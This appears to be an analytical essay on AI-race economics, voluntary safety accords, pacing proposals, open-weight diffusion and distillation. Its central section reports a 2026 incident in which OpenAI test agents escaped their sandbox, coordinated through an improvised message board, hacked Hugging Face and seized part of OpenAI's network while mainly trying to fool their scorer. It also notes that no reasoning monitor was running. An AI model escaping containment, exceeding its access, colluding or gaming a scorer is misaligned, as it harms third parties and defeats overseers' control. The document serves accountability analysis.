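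But legal uncertainty can stop cooperation that a court would eventually allow. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages even if they expect to win, and the subscribers sued so quickly that this fear seems reasonable. Federal agencies could easily reduce the uncertainty. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. They could use new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a safety pause. Nobody has shown that the companies had the motive implied by "ruse", but the companies have not explained why they need protection for more than a few well-defined conversations, ideally with an official in the room.

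The companies had asked for a waiver partly because legislation seemed unlikely. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for rules or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies, which he thinks could end in catastrophe.

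### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches especially for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
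2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. For now the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

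The accord has no penalties, no limit on speed and no requirement to publish audit results. It is also weaker than INPO's system for American nuclear utilities, which is backed by a regulator. Auditors under the accord report to the audited company's own board, so rivals, unlike INPO's members, may never learn who has fallen short.

Gan used his model to estimate the effect of such audits if they made every laboratory raise the safety share of its compute from 5 to 25 per cent. Because of diminishing returns, five times the compute makes safety knowledge build up only about 1.6 times as fast. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, whereas the same safety share with a common speed limit would reduce it to 4.1 per cent.

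Greater safety makes each month of haste less dangerous, so the laboratories raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which cancels part of the benefit. Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. If the same effort produced a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but the laboratories speed up and it falls only to 66 per cent.

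These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Putting 75 per cent of compute into capability research and 25 per cent into safety leaves none for serving customers, and no real company could run that way for long. Gan's model allows this because he leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs. He also does not model the audits. Outside auditors who learn a company well might later be able to verify a speed limit, so the accord could make a stronger agreement easier to police even if it slows nobody now.

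### Holding back alone

Anthropic's early promise to admit evaluators slowed it only slightly. Gan also calculated what would happen if one of three racing labs cut its capability research while the other two responded as they liked.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
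| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even near-total restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27 per cent of what a common rule would. Most of that comes from the restrained laboratory's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had carried on at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 per cent, and their slowing down lowers it by only about four more percentage points. The rivals slow down a little because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize instead of one in three, so each has less to gain from another month's lead.

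Gan found that when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the winner's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where *N* is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is three with three laboratories and eight with four. This suggests that a developer that slows down is more likely to be followed when there are fewer laboratories.

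In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that withdraws leaves its chips and staff to the others, which then have more resources each and put a smaller share of them into speed. In Gan's model, a laboratory that holds back keeps its compute and uses it for customers, so its rivals gain no resources. A real company that slowed down would probably fall between the two, keeping its data centres but losing some researchers and investors to its rivals. In both models, the firm that holds back bears the whole loss from doing so and gets only part of the benefit.

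The companies have long anticipated this problem in their safety documents. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would also have to remain stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would then add little to the existing danger. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did too, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

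Such clauses match the reasoning of the players in Polborn's model, who loosen their precautions because the least careful player already determines the risk. That reasoning fails if every system is a separate chance of an accident, as in Gan's model, because each developer that relaxes its precautions then adds to the risk. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival limits how far it can relax, but it may relax further if the rival does so again.

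OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. This would leave fewer developers racing at the most dangerous moment, but OpenAI would first have to judge the competitor trustworthy.

### The November proposals and their critics

In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier in general. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would largely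 remove the antitrust problem, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for one.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the waiting period might reduce the risk. Delaying all three laboratories by three months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 69 per cent. If the rule applied to four successive models, the delays would add up to a year, which would lower the chance to 47 per cent if used in the best way.

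Critics who see the plan as protection for incumbents can point out that its author, Amodei, runs a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) noted this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". A common speed limit does tend to keep companies in their current order, because they all wait equally long. Replying to a critic on X, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few chosen companies through regulation and distributing it widely, and pointed out that many people see regulation as a constraint on corporate power.

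The details of the plan partly support him. A wait before using a much stronger model binds whoever is ahead, and challengers still catching up may never trigger it. Established companies also tend to favour federal laws that override stricter state laws or shield them from lawsuits. Amodei wants neither, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He would let states go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. But permanent evaluators and repeated audits cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic.

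Other critics think the plan does too little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, doubts this. He considers the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate", so he sees little gain from a company racing to set an example.

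Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous full speed would be. Gan's calibration assumes that a twelve-month halt at the start of the takeoff period, with no growth in compute during the halt, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Anyone who believed those numbers would want a much longer halt. If the chance at full speed were 25 per cent instead, the same halt would cut it to 10 per cent, and a year might look like a reasonable compromise. But the practical objection to a pause also applies to Amodei's own plan, because without a law or a way to check on rivals, no developer has to wait 90 days.

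People who fear losing to China object to any slowdown that binds only American companies. Selten's theory of cartels partly supports them, since an outsider profits when the members restrain themselves. Amodei shares some of this fear. He wants the United States to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back.

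The size of the lead limits that argument. If American companies are eight months ahead, a rule that delays them by six months leaves them two months ahead, and one that delays them by a year puts them behind. But the lead may shrink by less than a month for each month of delay. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by distillation, so slower progress at the frontier would leave them less to copy.

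## Holding a developer to account: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

An auditor, a regulator or a court can restrain a developer only if somebody finds out what it has done. The break-in at Hugging Face, which led to the calls for a slowdown, is the best test so far of whether somebody does. OpenAI has strong rivals and works in a country with independent courts, so this ought to be a favourable case for accountability.

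OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products have, and OpenAI believed the test environment was sealed. Agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is mainly evidence about accidents.

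### Who found out

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using forbidden internet access and an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage and testing resumed, but the people leading the repair did not realise that agents were cooperating. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

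Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm about OpenAI's internal network, but the alarm at first seemed unrelated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI system. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

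The discovery therefore depended on two companies, each with its own records and reasons to look. Between 13 and 19 July the agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. No other company had independent records of that episode, so the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitor was running on this evaluation. Outsiders could not have known the monitor was missing, and OpenAI's customers had no reason to ask.

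### Investigators by invitation

Three days after the admission, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were pressing for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own findings on 29 July, and OpenAI published its report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's version notably less technical and noted that it omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

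OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for preventing a repeat because, if the investigators are right, hiding the answers would not have removed the main motive.

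OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the dates it could cover. The agreed list of seven questions excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated and what it planned to fix. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could request data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Because there was far too much material to read, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, and they acknowledged that it might have misled them.

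METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they wrote that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though not their conclusions. OpenAI did invite them back twice when they said that their data were incomplete, and the number of agent records they could study rose from about 285 to 1,300. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, still called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and thought a law should require it if companies would not volunteer it.

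The cost would not be a serious obstacle. Three people for six days is 18 person-days on site. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigating 80 incidents at the same rate would take 1,440 person-days (six or seven full-time investigators for a year) and about $32 million of computing. Most of those incidents were presumably much simpler than this one.

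### Two pauses and a lawsuit

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and in August it delayed the release of one called Astra because of its hacking abilities. A White House official said the company had volunteered this information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign. She argued that pacing means developers taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guaranteed they would.

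The repairs were not enough. In late September OpenAI paused training again after its agents had escaped a secure test environment the weekend before (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The second pause came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Transluce, an outside evaluator, also reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI has not confirmed that attempt. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

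These pauses were a real burden that OpenAI imposed on itself, but nobody outside the company could check when they ended or why. By mid-November OpenAI had a new model in second place on Artificial Analysis's index, so it was still in the leading group.

California was the first government to sue OpenAI over the break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some leverage over the company. He was among the officials who approved its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI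 misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants an order to stop the unlawful practices, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The total would depend on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge counted a million misled users instead, it would be $5 billion. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

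No court had ruled on the case by early December. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and cited its published reports as proof of good faith. Those reports also contain admissions that help the state, such as the missed warnings in May, so another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Besides the state's claim of carelessness, OpenAI is defending itself against the subscribers' claim that it agreed to slow down.

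### Judging one developer by the others

OpenAI's defence raises the question of whether 80 losses of control is a lot, which nobody can yet answer. The economist Andrei Shleifer addressed the same kind of problem in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He was writing about local monopolies, such as water companies, whose regulator does not know how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator lets each company charge whatever its service costs, no company has a reason to cut costs. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere.

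Suppose three water companies each sell a million units a year at a cost of $10 a unit, and new pumps costing $1.5 million would cut the unit cost to $8. For each unit a company sells, the regulator pays it the average unit cost of the other two. It also pays a lump sum equal to the other two's average spending on pumps. If only one company buys pumps, it receives $10 million, spends $8 million on supply and $1.5 million on pumps, and gains $0.5 million. If it is the only one not to buy them, it receives $8 million plus $1.5 million but spends $10 million, and loses $0.5 million. Each company is $0.5 million better off buying the pumps whatever the others do, so all three buy them and break even, and customers pay less. If the pumps cost $2.5 million, more than they save, no company buys them. The companies therefore buy the pumps only when the savings exceed the cost, and the regulator doesn't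 need to know in advance whether they will.

An overseer of AI developers could apply the same idea to safety. It might secretly plant the same 20 examples of misbehaviour in each developer's test systems and count how many the developer's monitors catch. If one developer catches 12 and its rivals catch 16 and 18, it is five below their average, and the overseer can fine it or order improvements. If all three catch about 12, the task is probably hard and the developers need research more than punishment. With only one developer, the overseer could not tell whether a score of 12 meant weak monitoring or a hard task.

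Raw incident counts would be a poor measure of a developer's safety. A developer with 80 failures in ten million test runs has a lower failure rate than one with 20 in one million, and a developer that looks harder will find more. Fines per reported incident would fall most heavily on the company with the best monitoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Logs in a common format would let an overseer test OpenAI's claim that it is no worse than other developers.

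Comparing developers with one another has limits even with good data. If all three are careless, matching the average doesn't show that a developer is safe, and Japan's peer inspections had the same weakness. Three companies that meet regularly could also quietly agree not to outdo one another, and Shleifer recognised that collusion would undermine his scheme. The method also requires a regulator willing to let a poor performer go bankrupt, because companies that expect a rescue have little reason to improve.

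### Rivals, leavers and a defendant

Rivals can also help hold a developer to account, because they employ people who can tell whether its explanations make sense, and they gain if customers learn of its failures. In July, though, the decisive evidence came from Hugging Face, the victim, which had its own logs. A competitor usually sees no more of OpenAI's internal testing than the public does. A competitor that has had similar incidents may also keep quiet to avoid having its own exposed.

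Staff see much more than outsiders do, and California supports its case with a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control. A safety specialist who falls out with one developer can look for similar work at two or three others, which makes it easier to object or resign. Several senior people left OpenAI around this time, including its heads of ethics and safety systems. Axios did not give their reasons, so the departures are not evidence of protest. They do show a drawback of such mobility, since a company that loses its safety staff may be less able to prevent the next accident.

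OpenAI was also clearly the company to sue. It ran the models on its own computers, kept the records, and could shut down the main model and lock away its weights. It has enough money to pay for considerable damage, but not for a catastrophe, which even the reactor owners' pooled liability would not cover.

### Dependence and leverage

Companies can also resist supervision more easily when there are few of them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise better than a public in which each person has little at stake. Economists call this regulatory capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of three developers $1 billion a year and be worth $10 billion a year to 330 million Americans, about $30 per person. Each developer would have good reason to spend many millions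 on lobbyists, while few citizens would give up an afternoon to support the rule. If 3,000 developers shared the same $3 billion cost, each would lose $1 million a year and hope that the others paid for the lobbying.

A government can also be reluctant to restrain companies that it needs. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Governments would probably be most reluctant if all three leading developers had the same fault, as METR's findings suggest they might. A rule that suspended every developer with that fault would stop all frontier development, and few governments would enforce it. It helps that the companies answer to more than one overseer, as when California sued while the White House held back.

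Developers also depend on the government. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

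This is reassuring for anyone worried about misuse, because one department took a company's best models off the market for 19 days, which no government could do to a thousand suppliers. It is less reassuring for anyone worried about power concentration, because the same department could do it for other reasons, such as to punish a company that had criticised the president. Published criteria would make that easier to detect, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Nobody outside the federal government can therefore compare the developers' results under the framework or check whether the government treats the companies equally.

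The framework would also have missed the model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI built that model for internal research, so it had no release date from which to count back 30 days. An overseer concerned about accidents needs access during training and testing. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed and the outside auditors in the White House accord might eventually provide it.

### One developer, or thousands

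If OpenAI had been a private monopoly, California could still have sued and Hugging Face could still have published its logs. But the state would have had no rival to compare OpenAI with, unhappy staff would have had no similar company to move to, and a judge considering an injunction would have had to take into account that it might cut off the only supply of advanced AI.

A state-run monopoly would be even harder to investigate if it worked in secret. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let it withhold the report on national security grounds. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed no details of the secret equipment. An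 AI project with military uses could make the same argument about almost any accident. But governments can choose to be open. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission questioned NASA's managers in public, which no one has yet done with OpenAI's managers. Whether a single state-backed project would have to be that open depends on how governments design it.

With thousands of developers, a regulator could compare many companies and would have less reason to fear any one of them, but would often not know whom to punish. OpenAI searched its own records and came forward, but someone running a copied model on rented computers might never notice an escape and would have little reason to report it. Suppose an accident does $50 million of damage. A large developer with a 90 per cent chance of being identified expects to pay $45 million, so a $1 million safeguard that prevents the accident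 is worth buying. An operator with only $100,000 and a 20 per cent chance of being identified expects to pay at most $20,000, and saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

Wide release would have helped METR in one respect, since anyone can question a model whose weights are public. But nobody can do what OpenAI did in July and lock a model away once its weights are public. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of the models behind the break-in.

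## Open-weight models and the spread of capability

How soon open-weight models match those behind the July break-in depends on how far they trail the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that lag in days. For each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

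The lag of open models grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one. Launch-day figures, such as Kimi's 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, therefore understate how far behind open models usually are. The launch-day lag also shows no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

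Most other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, and the British government's AI safety institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public questions. For misuse, half a year is probably a better estimate of the lag than 93 days.

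The lag may be shrinking. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, uses METR's data on the length of task a model can complete to estimate in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. But open models that learn from closed ones have less left to learn as the gap narrows, so they could easily start to catch up more slowly.

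Open-weight models are also popular. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send work to hundreds of competing models, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In July 2026 its five most used models were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By August Chinese models carried more than 60 per cent of its traffic, according to Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026). Their share among American companies was about the same, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs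 Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That figure excludes Chinese models outside the top nine.

OpenRouter handles a small part of the market and none of the traffic that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. At that rate, it handles more in a week than OpenRouter did in its November week. Yicai Global notes that Chinese companies struggle to make money from this traffic, because customers with valuable tasks often still pay for foreign models.

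### Copying the leader's answers

Followers keep up partly by distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error behind those answers, so the copier can skip much of it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the exchanges would have cost $800,000 in total, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The copier still needs a capable model of its own to start from. The copier can also discard the questions that the stronger model refused to answer, and so acquire the skill without the safeguards.

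On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies claim that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They allege that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use, disguised where their requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

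Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reported that China's foreign ministry responded the next day, calling the accusations unfounded and attributing China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies use it too, and that China would retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, add that the advisory gave no evidence. Both governments accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but the American complaint is about fraud and breach of contract, which the Chinese statements largely do not address.

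It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, concludes that distillation could undercut American restrictions on chip sales. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

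### Small chances and many actors

Nobody can recall published weights, so any danger in them lasts as long as someone keeps a copy. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each month of enabling a serious attack. If its developer only sells access and withdraws the model after three months, the total chance of an attack is about 3 per cent. If the weights circulate for five years, it is about 45 per cent. But defences improve in the meantime, and if they halve the monthly chance every six months, the total stays below 9 per cent however long the copies last.

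The risk of disaster also depends on how many people run a model. If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three actors at 5 per cent each, that chance is 14 per cent. With a hundred actors at 0.5 per cent each, it is 39 per cent, although each actor is a tenth as likely to cause a disaster. To match the three, each of the hundred would have to reduce its risk to about 0.15 per cent.

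The formula overstates the danger if the actors' failures are linked. A hundred operators running copies of one model with one hidden flaw may all fail together or not at all. The chance of any disaster is then close to 0.5 per cent, though the disaster would begin in a hundred places at once. The overall chance also falls if the other operators take more care after a first small accident.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and the members disagree about whether it is wise, the most optimistic one decides for all, even if every member means well. In one of their invented examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too dangerous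 to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing any of them would do 1 unit of harm. Each developer estimates the effect with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, and the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent. If publication required a majority of the five, the chance would be 3 per cent. Giving each developer a veto creates a similar problem. If publication would do 1 unit of good, the chance that at least one developer mistakenly blocks it would also be 58 per cent. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason for developers to decide together, and they may decide to publish.

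The curse is weaker when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the developers relied on one evaluator's test, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent, however many developers there were. Consultation also can't resolve disagreements that come from self-interest. A company that trails the leaders gives up little by publishing its model, and may take customers from rivals that charge for similar ones. The developers who would need to consult each other are also split between two rival countries, the United States and China. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but no American ban could have withdrawn weights that Chinese companies had already published.

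### The case for diffusion

The main argument for diffusion is that if one company or government held the only strong AI, everyone else would depend on its goodwill. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 19 days in June 2026, whereas users of a published model could have kept using it. Mozilla gives smaller examples of this independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

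These projects show that people can do without a supplier. Whether they could resist a hostile supplier depends on how strong their models are and how many copies they can run. Publishing weights spreads knowledge more evenly than power, because access to chips is unequal. A company with a million chips and a university with a hundred may have the same weights, but the company has ten thousand times as much computing power to run them. The chips also come from very few suppliers.

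The spread of capability also gives defenders the tools that attackers have. A hospital can find weaknesses in its software with the same model a criminal would use. But defenders benefit most if they get the tool first. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. If open models take six months to match such a system, an organisation with early access that needs three months to repair its software will finish in time, but one that needs nine will be exposed for three. Biological threats are harder to prepare for, because a software patch can protect millions of machines within days, while a vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture. The delay before open models catch up is therefore a safeguard, and publishing the strongest models immediately would remove it.

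Outsiders can also test a published model, study its internal workings and check one another's results without anyone's permission. But they may lack information about its training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. A researcher who doesn't know what a model was trained on may miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

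Supporters also argue that different models make different mistakes. *Beyond Monoliths*, several of whose authors work for the AI company Martian, proposes sending each question to the most suitable of many specialised models and using other models as judges. One of its arguments rests on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of eleven judges is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of them is right about 99 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge and is right about 25 per cent of the time.

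Distillation weakens this argument because models trained on the same teacher's answers tend to inherit the same errors. If all eleven judges repeated one teacher's answer in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, the majority would be right about 89 per cent of the time. Voting also works only for decisions that a group makes together. Ten sensible models can outvote an eleventh that recommends a bad medicine, but a vote would not stop the eleventh from attacking a power station.

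### One dominant AI or many

Much early writing on AI risk assumed that the first system able to improve itself would quickly leave all others behind. Its makers would then have a single chance to give it the right aims, and any developer who came second would lose everything. If many systems of similar strength exist, a badly designed one is less likely to be fatal. The others may be able to contain it, and developers can learn from its faults. A company that comes second loses some customers rather than everything, so it has less reason to cut corners.

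Which of these futures is more likely depends on how fast AI capability grows. A developer 93 days ahead whose system doubles in capability every year has about 1.2 times its follower's capability. If capability doubled every ten days, the same lead would give it more than 600 times its follower's capability. Training a new model currently takes months, which makes the future with many systems more likely, but an AI that could improve itself without retraining would make the future with one system more likely.

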